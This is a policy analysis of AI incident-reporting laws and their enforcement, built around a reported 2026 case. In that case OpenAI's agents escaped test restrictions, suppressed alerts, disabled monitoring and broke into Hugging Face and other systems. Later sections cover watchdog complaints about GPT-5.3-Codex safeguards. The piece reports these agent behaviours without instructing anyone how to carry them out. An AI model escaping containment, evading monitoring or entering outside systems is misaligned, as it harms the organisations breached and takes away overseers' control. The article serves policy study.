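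The statute's condition about evaluations excludes only those designed to elicit deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion by describing it as expressly covering the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the condition was arguably met. OpenAI's later account supports their view, because the agents first got around their restrictions during training, when no evaluation was under way.

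Arnold and Llerena consider increased catastrophic risk the hardest condition to satisfy. The intrusion did limited financial damage and fell far short of the mass injuries or billion-dollar losses in the statute. But OpenAI called the event a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now get around technical controls. It would therefore be awkward for OpenAI to argue that the event demonstrated no increase in risk, though it could still argue that the increase was too small to be material.

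The case for a duty to report was therefore stronger at the end of August than in July, though a court could still reject it over the last condition. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's emergency office, had already given the office's position at the August 10 hearing, saying that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold". That was 16 days before METR and Redwood Research published their findings about the logs.

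Arnold and Llerena also object that, under this category, a developer has to know whether its model deceived it and how much the risk has grown before it can tell whether it must report. Incident reports are supposed to help answer those questions.

New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in identical words, so their shorter deadline of 72 hours would have made no difference. The common rule probably required no developer to report such an event, so in this case it treated them all alike.

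### What California would have received

Even if the law had required a report, the public would have learned very little from it. A report only has to give the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short description and whether the event involved internal use of a model. Reports are exempt from the state's public records law. The emergency office can share them with the governor, the legislature, other state agencies or the federal government, but the public gets only an annual summary, starting in January 2027, that combines the incidents and leaves out the companies' names.

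Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents, so Hugging Face or an advocacy group could have filed a report. The office must review reports from developers, but it can choose whether to review reports from the public.

OpenAI may still have to tell California something in its regular confidential summaries of risks from internal use. But Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty that applies only to assessments a company has carried out gives the company a reason to do fewer or less rigorous ones.

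KQED contrasts this with California's data breach rules, which require a hacked company to disclose that it lost data. No comparable law required the company whose models did the hacking to disclose the intrusion publicly.

### Would SB 1047 have covered it?

Senator Scott Wiener told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion because the bill had several ways to trigger a report. The text of *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) mostly supports him.

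The bill required developers to report any "artificial intelligence safety incident" to the attorney general within 72 hours. Two of the events it listed fit the intrusion closely: a model autonomously doing something no user had requested, and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. An event could qualify without injury or deception, and the definition made no exception for evaluations. The bill applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, which very probably included the main model involved in the intrusion.

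But SB 1047 also required an incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". Critical harm meant mass casualties, at least $500 million in damage from certain kinds of attack or autonomous crime, or comparably serious harm. OpenAI could have argued that a contained break-in reveals an existing risk without increasing it. SB 53 may be easier to satisfy here, because an incident only has to demonstrate increased risk. Wiener is probably right overall, because SB 1047 had one difficult condition where SB 53's deception category has three.

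If the deadline ran from July 20, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, a report to the attorney general would have been due by July 23, two days after OpenAI went public. The bill would have helped more if the events of early July had also counted. A report on the security incident that OpenAI opened on July 5 would have been due on July 8, shortly before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. But the deadline ran from when a developer had enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred, and OpenAI could have replied that the people in charge did not yet understand what they were seeing.

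Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, put more emphasis on other parts of SB 1047. He told Mission Local that the bill could have led to mandatory audits and required companies to do more to prevent such losses of control.

### The European duty

Under the EU's AI Act, providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay", along with the measures they have taken in response. The Act does not make clear how severe an incident has to be, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. CSIS notes that the Code of Practice adds deadlines that vary with severity.

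Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, argues that the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. Other lawyers doubt that the Act covers such events at all. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that some of them think a research exemption covers this kind of testing. Their doubts matter most for models that a company uses internally and never plans to sell, like the one behind this intrusion.

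The duty has already led to one dispute. In September, a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, which it discovered later. The AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Did it cover the intrusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Injury, catastrophic harm, or deception that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk | 15 days | No, according to the state; arguable under the deception category |
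| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours | Not yet in force; the same doubts would apply |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Unrequested autonomous behavior, failed controls and other events that increase the risk of critical harm | 72 hours | Probably would have |
| EU AI Act | A serious incident | Without undue delay | Probably, though lawyers disagree |

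The EU's broader duty would have been hard to enforce at the time, because the Commission could not fine providers until August 2, twelve days after OpenAI's disclosure.

### Companies that disclose and companies that stay silent

Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In Anthropic's case, a model had gained access to three outside organizations. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover these incidents either.

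In July, KQED listed Meta among several developers that had revealed no such incidents, and cautioned that their silence did not mean they had none. Meta's disclosure soon confirmed this. A company that discloses one incident may still leave out others. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the May hijacking of a German website, which OpenAI had not disclosed.

Arnold and Llerena predict that while reporting remains almost entirely voluntary, companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than those that cooperate less. Some early evidence supports this. Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI to publish more after its first account. The EU's AI Office later sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a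 Euronews report. Both companies had disclosed serious events and would have deserved questions anyway, but officials could not have asked the same questions of a company whose incidents they didn't know about.

Suppose two labs each have four intrusions in a year. One discloses all four, while the other discloses only the one its victim traced. The first lab will look four times as dangerous in the public record. A law that made both labs disclose every intrusion publicly would correct this. A law like SB 53 would not, even with a wider definition of an incident, because the state's annual summary would count eight incidents without naming either lab. Advocacy groups would still find it easiest to criticize the more open lab.

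OpenAI's disclosure was also less voluntary than it looks. Hugging Face had already announced the break-in and was investigating it, so OpenAI had reason to expect that someone would trace the agents to it. A lab has less reason to report an intrusion if the victim hasn't noticed it.

Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders examine. According to Mission Local, METR and Redwood Research could study only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen warning signs in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how well it investigated and fixed the problem. OpenAI published some of its own failures, including the missed signs in May, but no independent party has reported who at the company knew what, and when.

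### Proposals for a wider duty

Arnold and Llerena would require companies to report loss of control or deception even when no one is injured. They would also include events that reveal unexpected capabilities or security failures. To limit the burden, a company could send a short notice first and the details later, and could report less urgent events periodically. A state agency could adjust the rules, investigate serious cases, and share what it learned with the federal government or with companies exposed to the same flaw. These requirements would clearly cover the Hugging Face intrusion, and probably the warning signs in May.

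In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, a request that later raised questions about the company's commercial motives. Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor those models for behavior that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information, The Next Web reports. That description fits the Hugging Face intrusion well, but the rule would probably miss an escape that stayed inside the developer's own network, which is when a warning would be most useful. On August 3, Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for a law forcing AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

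The emergency office replies that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". This is a fair objection to a very broad duty, since the office could easily overlook important reports if it received one every time an employee at an AI company clicked on a malicious link. But neither Arnold and Llerena nor OpenAI proposes such a broad duty. A rule limited to cases where a model itself enters an outside system without permission would exclude ordinary security problems and still cover the July 2026 intrusion. It would also burden companies very little, since the law requires only a short description of each incident.

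Governor Newsom's office offered a different defense, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the statute's annual review covers only the definitions that determine which models and developers the law applies to, so the legislature would have to revisit the definition of a critical safety incident on its own initiative.

OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and the definition appears not to have changed since. In November, Singer, Bateman and colleagues still listed sufficient reporting of serious incidents as something California needed to ensure. New York and Illinois will start using the same definition on January 1, 2027, unless they amend their laws first.

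## Which companies officials investigate

California's emergency office decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July 2026 intrusion, but in November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company over the incident under older laws. Officials often have several laws to choose from, and they never have enough staff to investigate every company. The common-rule argument depends on officials enforcing the rules equally against every developer.

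### Who can act, and with what powers

Only California's attorney general can seek SB 53's civil penalty, so the most a rival company or advocacy group can do about a violation is report it to him. SB 53 doesn't let him order a dangerous model off the market, but he can subpoena companies and sue them under general consumer law. Attorney General Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws, according to *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025).

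The European Commission has stronger powers, which Christoph describes as three increasingly severe steps. It can first demand documents and information. If these are not enough, it can evaluate the model itself, with independent experts and access to the source code. If it then finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, it can require the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can also settle a case by making a company's own commitments legally binding, without formally finding that the company broke the law.

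Under Article 101 of the AI Act, companies that withhold information face the usual maximum fine of 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, rather than the 1 percent or €7.5 million that Christoph gives.

The Next Web reported that the EU had sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June 2026. The Commission could only request access then, but since August 2 it has been able to fine a company that refuses.

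### How likely a fine has to be

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). At that rate, it takes in the equivalent of SB 53's maximum fine, $1 million per violation, in just under eight minutes. A developer with $600 million in annual revenue, just enough to count as large under the law, would need almost 15 hours.

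The maximum European fine is 3 percent of a company's turnover in the preceding financial year, so for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, the limit lags well behind current revenue. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic would earn $68 billion a year, and 3 percent of that is about $2 billion. But its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion. If that was typical of 2025, the Commission could fine it at most about $170 million in December 2026. In 2027 the limit would be more than $1 billion, because it would be based on revenue from 2026.

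As in the two-developer game, a company that cares only about money will comply if the expected fine exceeds what it would save by breaking the rule. The chance of having to pay must therefore exceed the saving divided by the fine. The table gives that minimum chance for a company of Anthropic's size, assuming officials always impose the maximum fine.

| Saving from breaking the rule | One SB 53 violation ($1 million) | EU fine based on 2025 revenue ($170 million) | EU fine based on current revenue ($2 billion) |
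|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 10% | 0.06% | 0.005% |
| $1 million | 100% | 0.6% | 0.05% |
| $10 million | No chance is high enough | 6% | 0.5% |
| $100 million | No chance is high enough | 60% | 5% |

SB 53's fine might therefore deter a company from skipping an easy duty, such as sending a short incident report, but it is far too small to deter one from rushing a release. Suppose skipping a month of promised tests let Anthropic release a model early and raised that month's revenue by 1 percent, or about $57 million. Even 50 certain fines under SB 53 would total less than that gain. A 3 percent chance of a $2 billion European fine would outweigh it, because the expected loss is $60 million.

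Actual fines are often well below the maximum, so the chance of being fined must be higher to deter violations. But an investigation can also drive away customers or lead to other lawsuits, so fines are only part of the deterrent.

If enforcement is unequal, the same fine can deter one developer but not another. Suppose breaking a rule saves $10 million and the fine is $170 million. If a lab that publishes a lot has a 20 percent chance of having to pay, its expected fine is $34 million and it will comply. If a secretive lab has a 2 percent chance, its expected fine is $3.4 million and it will break the rule.

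### The Commission's requests

The Commission began with a broad inquiry, and by August 26, 2026, it had sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models. Christoph had proposed something similar in May, because asking many companies at once would make such questions routine and reveal problems early. Waiting for a particular failure would have suggested that the Commission meant only to react.

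Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said in October that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, Constantin reports. One question was whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

The Commission then narrowed its attention to OpenAI and Anthropic. In October it asked both companies for more detail about how their agents had breached other organizations, and asked whether any of those organizations were in the EU. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson replied that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the answers. By early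 December, the Commission had neither announced a formal investigation nor fined anyone under these rules.

Bloomberg's sources thought the breaches could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, although the Act exempts research. If the Commission opens a case on that basis, the outcome will help settle how much of every developer's testing the Act covers.

The AI Office has a small staff, so it has to choose which companies to investigate. It has 34 people working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety, a Commission official told Soares. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an advocacy group, said about 35 people work on enforcement. That is roughly one for each company that received a request in August. She wanted the office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more people, if the EU's 2027 budget allows it.

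A few well-chosen cases can still influence many companies. The Commission opened its first case against a large online platform, X, within months of gaining powers under the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online content. It then opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. None of these resulted in a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they led other platforms to take the law more seriously.

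Politics could also affect which companies the Commission fines. After it fined Google about $1 billion under another EU law in July, President Trump threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs. Fining an American AI lab could provoke the same response, unlike fining Mistral, which is French. The reported plan to investigate two American labs suggests that the threat has not stopped the Commission so far, though opening a case is much easier than imposing a large fine.

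### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion in August and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of misleading the public about its safeguards and of knowingly testing dangerous models in an environment that could not contain them.

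The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws on its first page, neither of them SB 53. One is California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other lets public officials sue to stop a public nuisance, meaning something that harms or endangers a whole community. Both apply to businesses of any size in any industry, so Bonta could use them against a developer too small for SB 53's penalty.

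These laws also give Bonta stronger remedies than SB 53 does. The fine under the Unfair Competition Law is only $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading message, or each person it misled, as a separate violation. Bonta also wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Such an order could affect the company far more than a $1 million fine under SB 53.

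SB 53 could still come into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law lets a plaintiff rely on violations of other laws. Bonta alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies, which would violate SB 53 if those policies were part of the framework the company published under that law. But Bonta appears not to have sued any developer to seek the penalty in SB 53 itself during the law's first eleven months. In February, after a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53, the company told Fortune (2026) that it was confident it had complied.

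OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said Bonta's lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed similar intrusions, and Bonta has not announced lawsuits against them. But his complaint also says that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents had attacked a foreign government's database of health information. If other labs have had nothing on that scale, Bonta had good reason to start with OpenAI. Outsiders cannot tell, because no other lab has published a comparable count.

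Bonta also has a relationship with OpenAI that he does not have with its competitors, because a nonprofit foundation controls the company and California's attorney general supervises charities. When OpenAI restructured in 2025, he negotiated concessions that he said would ensure that "safety will be prioritized", according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). His office therefore had earlier knowledge of OpenAI and promises to hold it to, for reasons unrelated to how its safety compares with other labs'.

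Other states have also concentrated on OpenAI, mostly over harm to ChatGPT users. Florida sued first, on June 1, and named the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. The suit's ten counts include negligence, deceptive practices and public nuisance, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Eleven days later, a coalition of state attorneys general served a joint subpoena on the company, according to theinnovationattorney's *OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*. By mid-November, at least eight states were suing it. ChatGPT is the best-known chatbot, so OpenAI would probably attract the most complaints even if its product were no more dangerous than its rivals'.

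### A federal order against Anthropic

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls rather than a safety law to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). This was one of the most forceful official actions of the year. The models returned on July 1. The government made a milder demand of OpenAI, asking it to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI agreed.

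Losing a model for 19 days can cost a company far more than a fine. Anthropic earned about $127 million a day in the second quarter, going by the growth figures Fortune reported. If the two models brought in a tenth of that, withdrawing them cost about $240 million, equal to 240 maximum fines under SB 53.

The order shows that a government can stop a leading lab from offering a model, but it is a poor example of a common rule. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary system of government access to new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement, so other developers could not look up when they would have to withdraw a model. The government may have had a good reason to treat Anthropic's models differently. But in November the administration was refusing to release information about the system, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information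 on AI Testing Framework* (2026), so outsiders cannot easily check whether the government treats similar models alike.

### Whether officials start with the worst developers

The two companies that the Commission reportedly plans to investigate are both near the top of the Future of Life Institute's safety grades. If officials chose their targets by those grades, they would have begun with xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, which failed.

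Officials still had good reasons to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies' agents had entered other organizations' systems, whereas the grades mostly reflect companies' policies and disclosures. Both companies also build some of the most capable models, which could do the most damage in another escape. Officials seem to have started with the most serious incidents they knew about, which is reasonable as long as they have some way of finding the others.

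Meta is the best test of whether officials treat similar companies alike. It disclosed a similar incident in the summer. Because it has not signed the EU's Code of Practice, it could expect extra questions, and it may well have received one of the August requests. But Bloomberg's report on the planned investigations names only OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission has not explained the difference, though Meta's incident may have been less serious, or the Commission may have been satisfied with its answers.

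Officials have investigated xAI over other matters. In January 2026 Bonta opened an inquiry into sexual images of women and children that people had made with its model Grok. The images were a serious problem but not a catastrophic risk under SB 53. xAI had already sued him in December 2025 to block a separate law on disclosing training data, which it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A company that is quick to sue makes an investigation more expensive, and an office with few AI specialists might prefer an easier target. This is only a possible explanation, and the fact that OpenAI can also afford good lawyers counts against it.

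The Italian cases against DeepSeek also concerned personal data and warnings to users. The Commission did not name the companies in Asia that received the August requests. As of early December, neither California nor the Commission appears to have opened a public case over catastrophic risk against Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer.

Companies that disclose more give officials more evidence to use against them. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's announcement that its agents had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and a research report in which the company found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Bonta's accusation of deception depends on OpenAI's assurances about its safeguards, so he could not make the same accusation against a laggard that had given none.

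However, Bonta also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little. If he wins on that point, companies will have a reason to be more open with investigators, even if they become more careful about what they publish. The public nuisance claim does not depend on any promise, so he could bring it against a company that had never said anything about safety.

### What officials can demand and what they must explain

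Supporters of common rules can reply that an official's choice of target is less troubling than a critic's, because officials can compel evidence. A critic of a secretive lab has only what the lab publishes or someone leaks. Bonta obtained the figure of more than 80 losses of control directly from OpenAI, and the Commission can ask for a model's source code.

A company can still withhold a lot of information. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Pusateri says the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office. If they cannot agree, Bonta can ask a court to enforce the subpoenas, which no advocacy group could do.

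Officials also have to justify any action they take against a company. Bonta had to name the laws he relied on and describe the facts, and a judge will decide whether he is right. Before the Commission fines a developer, it must send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The company can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. Critics can accuse a lab without hearing from it first, though they risk a libel suit if they get the facts wrong. A careful lab therefore has more protection against unfair treatment in an official case than in a public campaign.

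But these duties apply only to the company that officials pursue. Bonta has to explain why he thinks OpenAI broke the law, but not why he has left Meta or xAI alone. Companies rarely win in American courts by arguing that they were treated unequally, because judges give officials wide discretion over which cases to bring.

Officials can probably choose most fairly by asking every covered developer the same questions, then investigating those whose answers reveal the worst problems. The Commission's August requests are a good start, because they required answers from companies that had volunteered nothing. Bonta's office says it is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with California law, but OpenAI appears to be the only AI developer it has publicly announced subpoenaing over these intrusions. Bonta could send Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI the same request for a count of the times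 they have lost control of their agents. Their answers would show whether OpenAI is unusually dangerous or was just the first company required to answer.

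## Watchdog groups after the laws take effect

Attorney General Bonta can demand answers from a developer, but an advocacy group must rely on what companies, employees and the state disclose. SB 53 increases the amount disclosed and makes it illegal for developers to break some of their promises. A group with one or two investigators must still decide whose documents to read first.

### What outsiders can see in California

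The most useful documents are the safety frameworks and the reports on each new frontier model that developers must publish. If a developer blacks out passages, it must keep the full text for five years so officials can ask for it later. Some companies publish only a summary in the first place. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, the safety report for a coding model released in February 2026, summarizes a longer internal document in its section on safeguards against hacking.

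Large developers send the state confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, and watchdogs cannot read them. This is a serious gap because the Hugging Face intrusion came mostly from an unreleased model. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses, according to Cal OES's reporting page, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*.

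Watchdogs can report incidents confidentially through the same page. From 2027 they will also have two annual summaries, one from the state on incidents and one from the attorney general on employees' reports, but neither will name companies. If they find a violation, they can complain to the attorney general, but SB 53 gives them no right to sue.

### Employees who report dangers

Employees know much of what companies leave out, but SB 53 protects only those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to act on it. SB 53 does not protect reports to journalists or watchdog groups.

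An engineer in another part of the company would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report conduct to officials only if that conduct is illegal, however dangerous it is. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments to SB 53 narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

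A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue, so calling these protections an "illusion" goes too far. If the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. But these provisions mainly help officials learn about dangers, and a watchdog group benefits only if the officials then act in public.

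### Channels in the European Union

METR (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the provisions of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. The EU's protections are broader than California's in some respects. In November 2025 the European Commission opened an online tool that lets people with a professional connection to a model provider report the provider anonymously to the AI Office. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. The directive covers contractors and former employees, and can protect someone who goes public after officials fail to act. It is less clear how much the directive would help an employee in San Francisco.

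The Act gives advocacy groups no formal right to complain to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. Only downstream providers, the companies that build their own AI systems on the model, have that right. Anyone can complain to a national authority about an AI system such as a recruitment tool, but the Commission alone supervises general-purpose models. A watchdog could try to persuade the scientific panel to alert the AI Office, or find a small company that builds on the model and is willing to complain.

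### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as "High" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the framework required for that rating (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

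The dispute is about one line in a table in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" before large-scale internal deployment of models with the High rating. Misalignment here means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. A model that is good at hacking might disable the systems OpenAI uses to monitor and contain it, so the company wanted safeguards even when only its own staff were using the model.

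OpenAI replied that the requirement applies only to models that also have long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. In the system card, it called its wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant High cyber capability "in conjunction with" such autonomy. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability, but acknowledged that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes.

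In the framework's table, the words "in conjunction with" and the mention of long-range autonomy appear in the column that describes the risk, but not in the column that lists the required safeguards. OpenAI reads the condition as applying to the safeguards too, which is somewhat reasonable because the safeguards are meant to address that risk.

However, the framework already proposes, in another table, a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that has long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity requirement also depended on autonomy, it would add very little, so the Midas Project's reading fits the text better. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post by an outside reader, likewise describes cybersecurity as the only category that triggers misalignment safeguards.

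Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that OpenAI was calling the criteria ambiguous rather than admitting it had not followed its plan. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he added. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is", because a company can choose its own plan and change it when necessary. His group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks independently.

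In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz raises an objection that would apply even if OpenAI's reading were right. OpenAI rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. He argues that it could not rule out long-range autonomy either, so it should have assumed the model had that too. OpenAI did monitor how its staff used the model, but it conceded that the monitoring came too late to prevent harm and would not have been adequate for a full safeguards report.

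OpenAI wanted to release GPT-5.3-Codex and also judged the model's autonomy. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, who helped design that company's original safety policy, as saying the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result. OpenAI's experts may have judged GPT-5.3-Codex correctly, but no independent body could check their judgment before the release.

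The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. By early December 2026, the office appeared to have announced no action over GPT-5.3-Codex, and no court had decided what the disputed line means.

### What the law changed

A similar case arose before SB 53 took effect. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on the MASK test. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent, according to Gallagher. xAI said the limit did not apply because it had designed the model for coding. Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* reported the breach the week Newsom signed SB 53.

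xAI and OpenAI both argued that a coding model fell outside their promises. Critics could accuse xAI only of breaking its word, because its promise was voluntary, but they could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI defended its compliance with SB 53 by arguing about what its own text meant. Mowshowitz thinks the main advantage of the legal accusation is that "OpenAI appears to have broken the law" is much easier to communicate than a complaint about an internal policy.

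SB 53 may not fully explain why OpenAI answered in detail, because the company had already set out its reading in the system card. An accusation of lawbreaking also makes journalists more careful about the company's side. On the day Nolan's article appeared, Fortune moved OpenAI's denial higher up and changed the headline to show that the company disputed the claim.

The complaint's most concrete result so far may be a weaker promise from OpenAI, which said it would state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework. That would remove the requirement as the Midas Project reads it. Mowshowitz also worries that critics are punishing OpenAI for making good commitments and for being honest about not meeting them.

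### A second complaint about OpenAI

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 at least three times during the year, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The complaint concerned OpenAI's May governance framework, in which the company promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

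OpenAI published no tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. It assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework and again said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. But the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, and agents had escaped from OpenAI's tests two months earlier.

Outsiders can check this complaint more easily than the first, because they only have to search three reports for the missing tiers. They still cannot tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers and left them out of the reports. If it did, it may have kept its promise to assess the models but failed to publish the risk summaries that SB 53 requires.

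### Which companies watchdogs have checked

The Midas Project tracks several companies on a public site called Watchtower. The table shows the cases Gallagher describes, along with the September complaint.

| Company | What the Midas Project objected to | Was SB 53 in force? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex | Yes |
| OpenAI | Missing risk tiers for three releases | Yes |
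| Google | No new published evaluations for an updated version of Deep Think | Yes |
| xAI | A model above the company's own limit on dishonesty | No |
| Anthropic | Detailed promises kept out of its legal framework, and a promise to pause dropped | Partly, but probably no violation |

The Google case depends on an inference. On February 12, 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said the existing evaluations applied because the update ran on Gemini 3 Pro, and later said Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety report. Gallagher suspects the updated Deep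 Think was already running on 3.1 Pro. If so, the public used that model for seven days before Google published a safety report on it.

The Midas Project has therefore not limited itself to one company or to the careful labs. But in the cases described here, it has publicly accused only OpenAI of violating SB 53. None of the cases involves Meta, Mistral or DeepSeek. Mistral and DeepSeek were missing from METR's list of the twelve companies that had published safety policies by December 2025, so watchdogs had no published policy to compare with their conduct.

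The available evidence can lead a critic to focus on companies other than the ones he thinks are worst. OpenAI had made a specific promise that Calvin could check, and he criticized the company over GPT-5.3-Codex. While doing so, he wrote that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were at least trying, and that xAI and Meta deserved relatively more criticism.

Limited staff makes this problem worse. Suppose a group has 40 working weeks a year. A complaint against a lab with precise promises takes four weeks and succeeds half the time, while one against a lab with vague promises takes ten weeks and succeeds one time in ten. The group can expect to win five cases a year against the first lab or 0.4 against the second. A win against the second would have to do 12.5 times as much good to justify choosing that lab.

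OpenAI also attracts watchdogs because it has obligations that its competitors do not. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) describes a letter in which more than 50 labor, philanthropic and civic organizations asked Bonta to revisit the agreement that let OpenAI restructure. *OpenAI Report Card* grades the company's compliance with that agreement. It found that OpenAI met the requirement to add a director who served only on the nonprofit's board about six weeks early. Even so, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the company's board.

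### Grading or suing several companies at once

Watchdogs can avoid singling out one company by applying the same test to all of them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies in six areas. Anthropic led in five, but OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a wider range of tests and worked with more varied outside testers. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

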